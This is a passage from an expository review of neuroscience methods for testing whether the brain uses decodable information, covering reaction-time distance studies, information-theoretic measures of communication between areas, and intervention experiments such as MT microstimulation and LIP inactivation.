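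A part of the LOC that matches behaviour in one task may not match it in another. In *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity*, Haushofer, Livingstone and Kanwisher (2008) tested whether patterns in the LOC followed the physical similarity of shapes or how similar they looked to people. The patterns followed perceived similarity in the posterior fusiform part of the region but not in the lateral part, called LO. Williams and colleagues had found a link to behaviour in LO but not in the posterior fusiform part. Haushofer and colleagues think the results probably differ because the two studies addressed different questions, and they add that the differences between their own shapes were subtler.

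### Distance from the classifier's boundary

Reaction times allow a finer comparison, because they vary even when every answer is correct. The patterns for which a linear classifier's weighted sum g(x) is zero form the boundary between the categories, and a pattern's distance from it is

|g(x)| / √(w₁² + … + w_d²)

where w₁ to w_d are the weights. Ritchie and Carlson (2016), in *Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics*, connect this distance to signal detection theory, psychologists' standard account of how people tell two kinds of stimulus apart. Suppose that responses to animate objects follow a bell curve centred m units to one side of the boundary, and responses to inanimate objects follow one centred m units to the other side. Both curves have standard deviation σ, and both kinds of object are equally common. If a response falls x units towards the animate side, the odds that the object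 is animate are

e^(2mx/σ²)

With m and σ both equal to 1, a response 0.2 units from the boundary gives odds of about 1.5 to 1, while one 2 units away gives odds of about 55 to 1. People usually decide faster when the evidence is clearer. If the brain decides from the same activity as the classifier and divides it in a similar way, people should decide faster about objects farther from the boundary.

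Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues (2014), in *Reaction time for object categorization is predicted by representational distance*, tested this prediction with existing fMRI scans of inferior temporal cortex, a region that distinguishes well between kinds of object. One group of people had viewed 92 pictures of faces, bodies, natural objects and artefacts in the scanner. A second group judged as quickly as they could whether each object was animate. They responded faster to objects whose activity patterns in the first group's brains lay farther from the boundary between animate and inanimate objects.

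*Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization* (Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson, 2015) used MEG to find out when the link between decoding and behaviour appears. The study analysed recordings from 29 people who saw 24 pictures, each with a small letter on top. In some runs people judged whether the object was animate, and in others they ignored it and judged whether the letter was a vowel. Using the recordings, a classifier could tell animate from inanimate objects as early as 60 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and it did best between 120 and 240 milliseconds. People took 469 milliseconds on average to respond.

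Distance from the boundary predicted reaction times at most points from 60 milliseconds onwards. This held even when the distances came from runs in which people judged letters and the reaction times came from runs in which they judged objects. The link therefore cannot come from preparing to press a button or from the effort of judging the object. As expected, the distances did not predict how quickly people classified the letters.

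The correlation disappeared between 160 and 180 milliseconds, although decoding remained good. Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson found that the animate objects were then all at about the same distance from the boundary, which left little variation for reaction times to correlate with. The gap is therefore poor evidence for their suggestion that the brain might not be using the information at that moment. They had also predicted that the correlation would appear at the time of best decoding, but they found this only when they analysed the 12 animate objects separately, which is a small set from which to generalise.

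### Where distance predicts reaction time

Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, extended the method to maps of the brain. For each voxel, they trained a classifier on the small cluster of voxels around it. They tested whether the classifier could decode the category and whether distance from its boundary predicted reaction times. The scans came from two earlier experiments with 15 people each, and the reaction times came from 50 people recruited online for each categorisation task.

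In the first experiment, the researchers could decode whether an object was animate at 11,745 voxels, but distance from the classifier's decision boundary predicted reaction times to animate objects at only 6,410. In the second, the numbers were 8,824 and 2,015. The gap was even larger for faces and bodies. The researchers could tell them apart at 10,661 voxels, but distance predicted reaction times to faces at just 226. They could also decode animacy in parts of the prefrontal cortex, but found no link there with reaction times.

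These counts can exaggerate the difference between decodable and usable information, because a voxel had to pass a different statistical test for each. Only 27 of the 118 objects in the second experiment were animate, so a real correlation with reaction times could easily have gone undetected. Grootswagers and colleagues warn that finding no correlation does not show that the brain ignores the information. The brain might combine signals over a wider area than their clusters covered, or use the information in another task.

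In both experiments, distance predicted reaction times for animate objects but did not do so at any voxel for inanimate ones. One explanation is that people look for signs of an animal and answer "inanimate" when they find none. The face and body task tested this idea, because "body" is not just the absence of a face. Distance still predicted reaction times only for faces, though people may have treated this task as "face or not" as well. Because the classifier's distances predict reaction times in only one of the two categories it separates, its high accuracy is a poor guide to how people decide between them.

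Visual features that happen to go with a category could also produce the correlation. If colourful objects are easier to identify, for example, they might get both faster responses and more distinctive patterns. *Using neural distance to predict reaction time* (Ritchie and Op de Beeck, 2019) controlled for overall shape by choosing pets, insects, tools and vegetables so that animate and inanimate objects were equally often long or round. In the LOC, distance still predicted reaction times for animate objects, with an average correlation of −0.58 after an adjustment for errors, but the correlation for inanimate objects was only −0.12.

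In early visual cortex, the neural measure had a correlation of −0.13 with behaviour for animate objects, although the researchers could not decode animacy there. The correlation is small, but it suggests that a measure from a brain area can be related to behaviour without showing that the area represents the category.

### Matching the structure of the patterns

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, who named the decoder's dictum in a 2017 paper, recommend studies of this kind. But they think it is not enough for a classifier's accuracy to rise and fall with a person's, because an area might contain information that correlates with behaviour but is in a format the brain can't use until later areas transform it. They propose instead predicting behaviour from the arrangement of the activity patterns, using a psychological model of how people make the judgement. Signal detection theory provides such a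 model for reaction times.

Researchers can also ask people how similar the objects in each pair are, measure how similar the brain's responses to them are, and compare the two sets of values. A set of 92 objects gives 4,186 pairs, so this comparison tests a theory against far more data than a single accuracy score does. Long Sha and colleagues made this comparison in 2015 with pictures of animals and inanimate objects. The brain patterns that best matched people's judgements lay along a continuum from less to more animate, rather than in two separate groups. A classifier could have divided the objects into animate and inanimate in either case, so its accuracy alone would not have revealed the continuum.

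Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein argue that when the arrangement of neural patterns predicts behaviour, it is implausible that the information is in a format the brain can't use. This is a good reason to prefer such evidence to accuracy scores, but several areas can share the same arrangement. Grootswagers and colleagues found correlations with reaction times in V3 and V4 as well as in later areas. They suggest that decision areas might read V4 directly, or that later areas might inherit V4's arrangement and pass it on. The correlation would be similar in both cases, so it can help to identify the format the brain uses without identifying the area it reads the information from. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein themselves say that the existing results are not enough to draw conclusions about representation.

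### Codes that are too poor and signals that are too good

Some studies compare the best performance a neural signal would allow with the best the animal achieves. This comparison can rule out a proposed code. If everything the animal knows about a stimulus comes through certain neurons, its choices cannot be more accurate than the best possible reading of those neurons. For example, a code that allows at most 70% accuracy cannot explain the choices of an animal that is right 90% of the time.

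Adam Jacobs, Sheila Nirenberg and colleagues used this reasoning in *Ruling out and ruling in neural codes* (2009). They studied the retina, which suits the test because everything an animal sees has to pass through the retina's output cells. They recorded all the types of signal needed to account for the animal's performance on a visual task, analysed the spikes over as long a period as the animal had used, and applied an optimal decoder. The decoder performed worse than the animal when it used only spike counts, so the animal must have been using finer features of the spike trains. *Rank Order Coding*, a later study of the retina, also treats spike counts as insufficient to match behaviour and looks for information in spike timing.

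The method works only if the recordings include everything that the animal could be using. In *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination* (Sriram, Li and colleagues, 2019), single neurons in the visual cortex of mice responded so rarely to barely visible gratings that none reliably indicated the tilt. Decoding improved quickly as neurons were combined, so the failure of single neurons did not rule out a code that uses many. Even if a code is accurate enough to support the animal's performance, the animal may not use it.

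Neural signals can also distinguish stimuli much better than an animal's behaviour does. *Neural Responses in the Primary Auditory Cortex of Freely Behaving Cats* describes cats that learned to distinguish fast from slow trains of clicks. In 30 neurons, a third of those recorded, the timing of the spikes was precise enough to distinguish all the click rates. But the cats did worse with trains of about 17 to 50 clicks a second, as the same neurons' firing rates predicted. This suggests that the cats were using firing rate rather than timing. Results from another 39 neurons support the opposite conclusion, because their firing rates distinguished the trains less well than the cats did, while their timing again did better. The comparison therefore depends on which neurons the cats were using, and the recordings alone could not establish that.

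Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues found a far larger gap in *High-precision coding in visual cortex* (2021). They recorded from up to 50,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice. A decoder could use the activity in V1 to distinguish gratings that differed in tilt by only 0.35°. The smallest differences that mice had detected in behavioural experiments were almost 100 times larger. Higher visual areas were nearly as precise as V1, with a threshold of 0.37°, so the information was not lost before it reached them.

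Five of the 50,000 neurons would be enough to explain the behaviour if neurons were equally informative and their noise were independent. Under those assumptions, the smallest detectable difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of neurons read, so a threshold 100 times larger requires 100², or 10,000, times fewer neurons. The mouse more likely combines many neurons with weights that are poor for this task, whereas the researchers fitted the decoder's weights to gratings whose tilts they knew.

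Stringer and colleagues also found that variation in V1 activity did not explain the mice's errors. They concluded that performance was limited by how later areas read the signals, not by noise in visual cortex. The mice may use precise information about orientation for something other than these judgements, but the result is still strong evidence that decoding can extract much more information than an animal uses in a given task.

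### Intersection information

The comparisons above involve the stimulus S, the neural response R and the choice C. Stefano Panzeri, Christopher Harvey and colleagues (2017) proposed counting a feature of neural activity as part of the neural code only if it carries information about the stimulus and also informs the choice. They call the overlap *intersection information*.

A neural response can carry information about both the stimulus and the choice without any overlap between the two. For example, an animal might guess at random while one recorded neuron always matches the stimulus and another always matches the guess. Together the neurons would carry 1 bit about the stimulus and 1 bit about the choice, but the intersection information would be zero because the animal's choices don't depend on the stimulus.

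Giuseppe Pica, Panzeri and colleagues turned the idea into a measure later in 2017. They relied on partial information decomposition, a method for dividing the information that two variables carry about a third into the part they share, the part unique to each, and the part available only from both together. Let SI(S : R, C) be the information about the stimulus that the response and the choice share, and SI(C : R, S) the information about the choice that the response and the stimulus share. Intersection information is the smaller of the two:

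I_II(S; R; C) = min[SI(S : R, C), SI(C : R, S)]

It cannot exceed the mutual information between any two of the three variables. In the example with two neurons, this gives different values for the used and the unused neuron:

| | Used neuron | Unused neuron |
|---|---|---|
| I(S; R), response and tilt | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| I(R; C), response and choice | 1 bit | 0.32 bits |
| I(S; C), choice and tilt | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
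| Intersection information | 0.53 bits | 0.32 bits |

In both cases, the intersection information equals the smallest of the other three values. The measure correctly ranks the neuron that the animal uses higher, but it gives 0.32 bits to a neuron that has no effect. A positive value therefore does not prove that the animal uses the response.

The difference between the neurons is clearer among trials with the same tilt, where the used neuron shares 0.47 bits with the choice and the unused neuron shares none. But this comparison would also pick out a neuron that reflected only the animal's habit of choosing left regardless of the tilt. Researchers therefore need to check both that a response carries information about the stimulus and that its variation predicts choices when the stimulus stays the same.

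### Shared noise and feedback

A neuron can pass both checks even if the animal does not use it. The example assumed that the two neurons make independent mistakes. If the unused neuron were a perfect copy of the used one, every number in the tables would be the same for both. Real neurons are rarely perfect copies, but neighbouring neurons often share some of their variation. An unused neuron can therefore predict an animal's choices on identical trials because it varies along with neurons that the animal uses.

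The choice may also affect the sensory area. Hendrikje Nienborg and Bruce Cumming (2009) tested this in two monkeys that were judging the depth of a pattern that changed at random during each trial. They measured how much each moment of the pattern influenced the choice and how strongly the activity of neurons in V2 predicted the choice. The two measures changed in opposite directions over the course of a trial, but they should have risen and fallen together if V2 activity predicted choices only because it helped to cause them. Nienborg and Cumming concluded that signals from higher areas, similar to those involved in attention, caused part of the link between V2 activity and the choice.

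In the study by Williams and colleagues, people who recognised a shape may have gone on thinking about it, which could have strengthened the pattern in the LOC after they had decided. The BOLD signal is too slow to show whether activity came before or after the decision, so this possibility weakens the case that people used the LOC pattern to decide.

Feedback is a less likely explanation for the results of the distance studies. The people whose scans Carlson and colleagues used had not made the judgements that supplied the reaction times, and in the MEG study the link remained when people were judging letters. Feedback from a decision about animacy can't explain a correlation in people who were not making that decision. But these studies average over trials, so they show which objects are easy to categorise, not whether a person's mistake on a particular trial came from the activity in that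 area. Williams and colleagues' design tests mistakes directly, but feedback could explain its results. To find out whether the activity caused the choice, experimenters have to change that activity, for instance by inactivating an area whose activity predicts choices.

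## Studies that record a sending and a receiving brain area together

De-Wit and colleagues think that whether V1's activity drives V2 or MT often matters more than whether it matches behaviour. They propose recording V1 and one of these areas at the same time and testing which aspect of V1's activity best predicts what happens next in the other area. The candidates include the overall firing rate, the timing of spikes, their phase (where they fall in the cycle of an ongoing rhythm) and the pattern across many cells.

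An experimenter could, for example, predict MT's activity first from the average activity in V1 and then from the output of a linear classifier trained on V1. If the classifier's output predicted MT's activity better, the pattern across V1 would be a better candidate than the average for the signal that MT receives.

### Gamma rhythms forward, alpha rhythms back

De-Wit and colleagues use *Alpha and gamma oscillations characterize feedback and feedforward processing* (van Kerkoerle, Self and colleagues, 2014) as their model for such an experiment. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues recorded from V1 and from V4, an area further along the visual pathway, while monkeys separated a figure from its background. An electrode in the cortex picks up the combined voltage of many nearby neurons, which rises and falls in rhythms. Gamma rhythms have roughly 30 to 90 cycles a second and alpha rhythms about 10.

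Gamma activity ran mainly from V1 to V4, and alpha activity ran from V4 back to V1. The layers of the cortex showed a matching difference. Signals from the eyes enter V1 mostly through layer 4, the middle layer. According to the summary in *Dynamic Computation in Visual Thalamocortical Networks*, gamma spread from layer 4 to the layers above and below, while layers 1, 2 and 5 drove alpha. Gamma was stronger when the figure lay in the neurons' receptive field, but alpha was not.

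Van Kerkoerle and colleagues also stimulated each area electrically. Stimulating V1 produced gamma, a fast rhythm, in V4, and stimulating V4 produced alpha, a slow one, in V1. De-Wit and colleagues incorrectly describe the stimulation as inducing the fast rhythm in V1 and the slow one in V4. The results support the claim that gamma travels from V1 to V4 and alpha from V4 to V1, but they don't show that V4 responds to V1's gamma rather than to some other feature of the stimulated activity.

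Later recordings make it harder to infer the direction of a signal from its rhythm. Gieselmann, Thiele and van Rossum (2022), in *Stimulus dependence of directed information exchange between cortical layers in macaque V1*, found that small stimuli produced gamma that began around layer 4, as expected. Large stimuli, which they used to bring out feedback, produced strong gamma that began in layer 5. *Dynamic Computation* also cites evidence that different visual areas generate alpha in different layers.

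*Distinct feedforward and feedback pathways for cell-type specific attention effects* reports evidence that some neurons respond to a rhythm in the voltage and that it isn't just a by-product. In monkeys doing an attention task, some V4 neurons tended to fire at a particular phase of V1's gamma rhythm, about a quarter of a cycle away from the phase at which V1's own neurons fired. V1's rhythm is therefore related to V4's spikes as well as its voltage. But the rhythm's direction doesn't reveal which of V1's many signals about the scene reach V4.

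### The V1 patterns that V2 follows

Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace*, looked for those signals in the pattern of activity across cells. They recorded groups of neurons in V1 and V2 of anaesthetised macaques and studied how responses varied from trial to trial while the picture stayed the same. As an example of the scale of such recordings, *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model* analysed 111 neurons from the upper layers of V1 and 37 from the middle layers of V2, which receive input from those V1 layers.

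The analysis starts by removing each neuron's average response to the picture, which leaves the fluctuations. Let X be a table of V1 fluctuations, with a row for each trial and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same for V2. Ordinary regression finds the weights B that best predict one from the other:

Y = XB + noise

Each column of B holds the weights for one V2 neuron, so predicting 37 V2 neurons could take 37 different weighted sums of V1 activity. *Reduced-rank regression* allows only m different sums, which all the V2 neurons have to share:

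B = UVᵀ

The m columns of U define the sums, and V gives how strongly each V2 neuron follows each sum. Researchers increase m until predictions on held-out trials stop improving. The V1 patterns that matter for the prediction form what Semedo and colleagues call a *communication subspace*.

The two voxels from the illustration of a linear classifier can serve as an example if we treat them as V1 neurons. They respond with 5 and 4, 8 and 7, and 2 and 1 on trials with one grating, and with the same values swapped on trials with the other. Suppose that three V2 neurons all respond to the sum of the two, with different strengths:

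y₁ = x₁ + x₂
y₂ = 2(x₁ + x₂)
y₃ = ½(x₁ + x₂)

One weighted sum predicts the responses of all three V2 neurons, so m = 1. The sum takes the values 9, 15 and 3 for either grating, so the V2 neurons carry no information about which grating is present. The grating can still be decoded on every trial from the difference x₁ − x₂, but these V2 neurons don't respond to that difference.

Real V1 activity showed a similar division. V2's fluctuations followed only a small subset of the patterns in V1, and these were not the patterns in which V1 fluctuated most. Because noisy data or recording few V2 neurons could also produce a low m, Semedo and colleagues used some V1 neurons to predict others. Interactions within V1 were less selective, so the restriction seems to come from the link between the areas.

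The division separates patterns of activity rather than groups of cells. Byron Yu, who co-led the study, explained in the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019) that a communication subspace depends on the weights of the connections, so it can exist whether or not every neuron projects to the other area. He also suggested that V1 might have a different subspace for each area it projects to. If so, a pattern that does not affect V2 may still be a signal to MT.

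This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing potential information that a particular receiver does not use. But the study was about fluctuations, not the stimulus. To apply it to a decoding result, a researcher would have to multiply the average difference between V1's responses to two gratings by B, to see whether any of that difference should reach V2. In the example, the difference is (1, −1), and multiplying it by equal weights gives zero. The test assumes that V2 responds to differences between stimuli with the same weights as to random fluctuations, which might not hold in an awake animal attending to the gratings.

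According to the tutorial *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), researchers have since found that pairs of brain regions often communicate through a few dimensions. *Hippocampal–Prefrontal Communication Subspaces Align with Behavioral and Network Patterns* extended the method to memory. During a spatial memory task, activity shared between the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex predicted behaviour, but local activity in either region alone did not. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, a theoretical paper, connects subspaces with rhythms. According to its model, V1 activity should predict V2 activity best, and through the fewest dimensions, at the frequency where the two areas' rhythms are most closely aligned. This frequency should rise with the contrast of the picture.

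### Information about a particular feature

Celotto and Panzeri's group approached the question of content through information theory. The standard measure of directed influence is transfer entropy:

TE(X → Y) = I(X_past; Y_now | Y_past)

This is the information that the sender's past activity provides about the receiver's present activity, beyond what the receiver's own past provides. It includes every kind of influence, so a change in activity caused by drowsiness that spread from V1 to V2 would count as much as information about the stimulus.

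Celotto, Bím and colleagues (2023), in *An information-theoretic quantification of the content of communication between brain regions*, introduced *feature-specific information transfer* (FIT). To count towards FIT, information about a feature S has to be present in the sender's past and in the receiver's present, but absent from the receiver's past. The measure uses the same kind of decomposition as intersection information and takes the smaller of two quantities:

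- the information about S that X_past and Y_now share and Y_past lacks
- the information about Y_now that X_past and S share and Y_past lacks

Taking the minimum keeps FIT from exceeding the transfer entropy or the information about the feature in either area. In simulations, adding transmission unrelated to the stimulus raised transfer entropy but lowered FIT.

Celotto and colleagues also applied FIT to recordings from rats in which anatomy predicts the main direction of information flow. Measured with FIT, information about touch and sight flowed mainly from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, to the cortex. Transfer entropy was about equally strong in both directions.

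Their main test on people used MEG. Participants saw ten striped patterns in a row and judged whether the average contrast was higher or lower than an earlier pattern's. They were right 75% of the time. Gamma activity carried information about contrast from V1 to V3A, a higher visual area, between 200 and 400 milliseconds after the patterns began. Across three visual areas, more of this information flowed forward than back. The forward flow was smaller when people answered wrongly, although transfer entropy was about the same on right and wrong trials.

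The last result links what one area receives from another to the person's behavior, which neither decoding nor the subspace study did. Celotto and colleagues conclude that the forward flow of stimulus information is key to correct choices. But FIT cannot exceed the information in the sender, so if V1 registered the contrast less well on some trials, FIT would fall and errors would rise even if transmission were unchanged.

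*Tracing the Flow of Perceptual Features in an Algorithmic Brain Network* (2015), by Robin Ince, Philippe Schyns and colleagues, introduced a predecessor of FIT called *directed feature information*. It is the transfer from one area to another minus the transfer that remains when the feature is held fixed. Celotto and colleagues object that the result is often negative, because it mixes information that the variables share with information available only from their combination. Suppose a receiver fires when the sender's state and the stimulus mismatch, as in the exclusive-or example. The sender's state alone gives no information about the receiver, but predicts it perfectly once the stimulus is fixed. The measure is then 0 − 1 = −1 bit, which makes no sense as an amount of information sent.

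Schyns, Ince and colleagues used their approach to study how people detect faces in partly hidden pictures. Information about an eye reaches the opposite hemisphere first. In *The Deceptively Simple N170 Reflects Network Information Processing Mechanisms*, they reported that it then passed to the other hemisphere with a median delay of 15.7 milliseconds. Celotto and colleagues applied FIT to EEG recordings of 15 people doing the same kind of task. They found that information about each eye flowed mainly from the hemisphere that received it first, while transfer entropy did not differ significantly between directions. *MINT*, a 2025 paper about a software toolbox, reports the same pattern for FIT. These findings are more credible than the statistics alone would make them, because anatomy requires the information to cross between the hemispheres somewhere.

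### Common input and indirect paths

Joint recordings can still suggest transmission where there is none. Suppose that a sender X matches a grating's tilt on 90% of trials, that a receiver Y responds later, and that Y's earlier activity carries no information. FIT is the same in three quite different arrangements:

| Arrangement | FIT | FIT after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Y copies X correctly on 90% of trials | 0.32 bits | 0.20 bits |
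| X and Y get the tilt separately, and each matches it on 90% of trials | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits |
| A third area sends X an exact copy of its own activity and later sends Y a copy that is correct on 90% of trials | 0.32 bits | 0.20 bits |

Celotto and colleagues test whether the areas are related on individual trials by pairing X's activity on one trial with Y's activity on another trial that had the same tilt. This shuffling lowers FIT when Y gets the tilt from X, because Y also gets X's mistakes. When X and Y get the tilt separately, their mistakes are unrelated, so shuffling doesn't change FIT and the test correctly finds no transmission.

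The test fails when a third area sends the signal to both X and Y. X and Y then have exactly the same joint probabilities as when Y copies X, so no statistic from the two recordings can distinguish the two cases. The N170 study argues that a third region sending the eye signal to both hemispheres at different delays could not explain its single-trial results. That argument is weaker if the third region also passes on its own trial-to-trial errors.

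Celotto and colleagues offer a version of FIT that discounts information already present in a third region, but researchers have to record that region. The measure also needs so much data that they can usually discount only one region, or one earlier moment, at a time. For V1 and V2, *Estimating null and potent modes* relies on anatomy instead. Local projections from V1 make up about 95% of the inputs to the recorded part of V2, and the paper concludes that this rules out a strong influence from surrounding areas. The anatomy does make an outside source less likely, but a small proportion of the inputs could still have a large effect, and changes in the depth of anaesthesia could make both areas fluctuate together.

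V1 can also influence V4 indirectly. If V1 drives an unrecorded area that drives V4, V1's past activity will help to predict V4's activity, even though V1 sends its signals to the unrecorded area. When regression compares the two areas at the same moment, it finds patterns that vary together regardless of which area affects the other. For this reason, *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* (2026) calls these patterns "additive interaction subspaces" rather than communication subspaces.

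Only an intervention can show that the receiver's activity depends on the sender's. In *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, Javadzadeh briefly silenced either V1 or a higher visual area in mice while recording from the other. Each area affected the other, but which neurons were affected changed within a tenth of a second. A single set of weights fitted to a whole trial would average over these changes.

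### Codes that the recordings miss

A failure to find communication is also hard to interpret, because each method tests only some of the possible codes. Celotto and colleagues' MEG analysis used the strength of gamma activity, so it could have missed a signal carried by the phase. *Estimating null and potent modes* averaged firing rates over 100 milliseconds, which removes most differences in spike timing. Linear regression would also miss a V2 neuron that fired only when the activity of two V1 neurons differed.

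fMRI connectivity studies have this problem in a severe form. Some simply correlate the BOLD signals of different regions. Others use dynamic causal modelling, in which researchers specify several ways the regions might influence one another and compare how well each accounts for the scans. *Cognitive task information is transferred between brain regions via resting-state network topology* goes further and tracks content. For every pair of 360 regions, it used one region's activity pattern and the connections between the two, estimated while people rested, to predict the task information in the other. Success shows that the patterns in the two regions are related in a way that fits their connections, but both patterns are still made of BOLD signals.

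De-Wit and colleagues describe how such methods could miss a real connection. If V1 neurons drove MT only when they fired at a particular phase, the BOLD signal in V1 might not correlate with the signal in MT, because BOLD presumably follows the overall amount of activity.

Averaging within a voxel can have the same effect, even without a code based on timing. If the two V1 neurons in the earlier example lay in one voxel, its signal would reflect roughly their sum. A V2 neuron that responded to their difference would change its firing whenever the grating changed, while the V1 voxel's signal stayed the same.

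## Studies that intervene on brain activity

When areas X and Y carry the same signal, Y may get it from X, or both may get it from a third area. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by silencing X, because Y loses the signal only if it came from X.

The same reasoning applies to behaviour. Take the imaginary animal with a "used" and an "unused" neuron. Suppose that each neuron normally fires for right tilts, and that the experimenter makes one of them fire on trials picked at random, whatever the tilt:

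| | Animal chooses right when the neuron fires by itself | Animal chooses right when the experimenter makes it fire |
|---|---|---|
| Used neuron | 100% | 100% |
| Unused neuron, independent mistakes | 82% | 50% |
| Unused neuron, perfect copy of the used one | 100% | 50% |

No comparison with behaviour could expose the perfect copy, but a single intervention does.

The direction in which an animal's answers change is also evidence. If the brain uses a neuron's firing as a sign of a right tilt, extra firing should make the animal answer "right" more often, even when that answer is wrong. Pain or distraction would make the animal less accurate without favouring either side.

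Interventions can support three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- **The area matters.** Behaviour suffers when the area is damaged or silent.
- **Its activity matters.** Changing the activity from trial to trial changes behaviour in the way its supposed content predicts.
- **A particular code matters.** The effect depends on one feature of the activity, such as which cells fire or when they fire, and not just on how much activity there is.

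De-Wit and colleagues point out that a typical brain lesion disrupts every possible code at once. So does ordinary transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head induces currents in the cortex. Either method can show that an area matters, but not which code it uses.

### Adding a motion signal in MT

In the motion area MT, neurons that respond most strongly to the same direction of movement are grouped in columns. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes a series of experiments on this area. Rhesus monkeys watched a field of dots in which a set percentage moved together and the rest moved at random. The monkeys then looked at one of two lights to report which of two opposite directions the dots that moved together had taken.

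In one experiment, the researchers injected a toxin into MT on one side of the brain. The monkey then needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction on the opposite side of the visual field. Its judgements on the same side as the injection did not suffer, and neither did its ability to tell the orientation of faint stationary gratings. MT therefore matters for seeing motion in particular. But Newsome and colleagues recognised that MT might only supply a steady, nonspecific drive to some other area that held the directional signals.

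Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome tested this by adding a signal instead of removing one. They placed an electrode where the neurons' preferred direction stayed the same over at least 150 micrometres. On half of the trials, chosen at random, they passed a weak current through it for as long as the dots were visible. The current should have directly activated cells within about 85 micrometres of the tip, roughly a single column.

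If later brain areas read these cells as a sign of upward motion, stimulating them should have made the monkeys report upward motion more often. The researchers tried 62 sites in three monkeys and found a significant effect at 30. At 29 of those 30, the monkeys' answers shifted towards the direction the stimulated cells preferred. If each effect had been equally likely to go either way, at least 29 of the 30 would have shifted in that direction only about once in 35 million times. In two experiments that Newsome and colleagues show as examples, the current had the same effect as making another 7.7% of the dots move together in one and another 20.1% in the other.

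The current probably biased the perceived motion rather than the eye movement, since the preferred direction and the positions of the lights varied from site to site. The effect also shrank or disappeared when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated cells respond to. In one case, stimulating two sites only 250 micrometres apart shifted the monkey's answers in opposite directions.

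This is strong evidence that the brain uses activity in these columns as a signal about direction, but weaker evidence about which feature of that activity carries the signal. The electrode delivered 200 pulses a second to many cells at once, unlike their normal response to moving dots. This changed their firing rates, spike timing and synchrony together, so any of these could have carried the signal. The current's effects may also have spread through synapses to other columns and areas. Nobody knows why stimulation had no significant effect at about half the sites.

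In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used optogenetics, in which researchers give neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein and then control them with light. The light suppressed small clusters of MT neurons that preferred the same direction of motion. When it cut their firing by more than about 45%, two monkeys chose that direction less often, as if the motion had weakened by 2.1 percentage points.

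On half of the trials, the monkeys could also decline to choose and take a small, certain reward, which they did most often when the motion was weak. Suppressing the neurons shifted the motion strength at which the monkeys were least confident, which a reluctance to look to one side would not easily explain. Adding and removing activity thus have opposite effects, as expected from the cells' preferred direction. But the effect of suppression faded over each session, and it was largely absent when the dots stayed on for longer than 350 milliseconds.

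### Silencing MT and LIP

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the parietal cortex, looked like the place where the brain adds up evidence about motion. Many LIP neurons fire before a monkey looks at a particular spot. While the monkey judges the dots' motion, the activity of these neurons rises if the monkey is going to look at that spot, and rises faster when the motion is stronger.

*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the decision depends on this activity. The researchers recorded from both areas in monkeys and calculated each neuron's *choice probability*, which measures how well its activity predicts the choice when the stimulus stays the same. A value of 0.5 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. They then injected muscimol, a drug that stops nearby neurons from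 firing but spares fibres passing through. They estimated that it silenced a sphere of cortex about 2.5 mm in radius.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

Silencing MT made the monkeys much worse at the task, although its neurons barely predicted their choices. LIP neurons predicted the choices well, but silencing LIP did not make the monkeys worse, bias them towards either side or change how heavily they weighed early and late motion. Judging the areas by how well they predicted choices would therefore have identified the wrong one as necessary for the task.

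Electrodes beside the injection confirmed that the drug had stopped LIP neurons from firing. The drug also affected behavior in a separate task, where the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets. They chose the one on the affected side about 9% less often, and their eye movements to it were less accurate. Katz and colleagues suggest that the decision signals in LIP may come from feedback or emerge from long training, or that LIP might contribute alongside other areas that can perform the main task without it.

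### Compensation by other areas

Disrupting a brain area can leave behavior unchanged even if the brain normally uses the signal there, because another area may carry the same signal or take over when the first fails.

The brain's use of information can also be hard to detect when it is spread over many cells. Suppose that an animal's choice depends equally on 200 neurons with independent noise, each as weakly informative as the voxels in the earlier calculation (d = 0.2). The animal then chooses correctly 92% of the time. Silencing 20 neurons lowers its accuracy only to 91%, and silencing 100 lowers it to 84%.

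Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* that compensation explains the result for LIP. They mapped the LIP neurons that stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement and found them across a region 6 to 10 mm long. They then silenced about one and a half times as much cortex as Katz and colleagues had. Two monkeys judged which direction dots were moving, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

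In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP less often than before. This bias usually faded within a few hundred trials and was almost gone by 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions. Averaging over whole sessions could therefore hide a real effect.

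Katz and colleagues had looked for such changes within and across sessions and found none. In six sessions, they had also placed both targets on the affected side to make it harder for the other hemisphere to help, and performance still did not clearly change. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that silencing only some of the relevant neurons could have produced a weaker effect and faster compensation. They did not identify which areas take over, or how.

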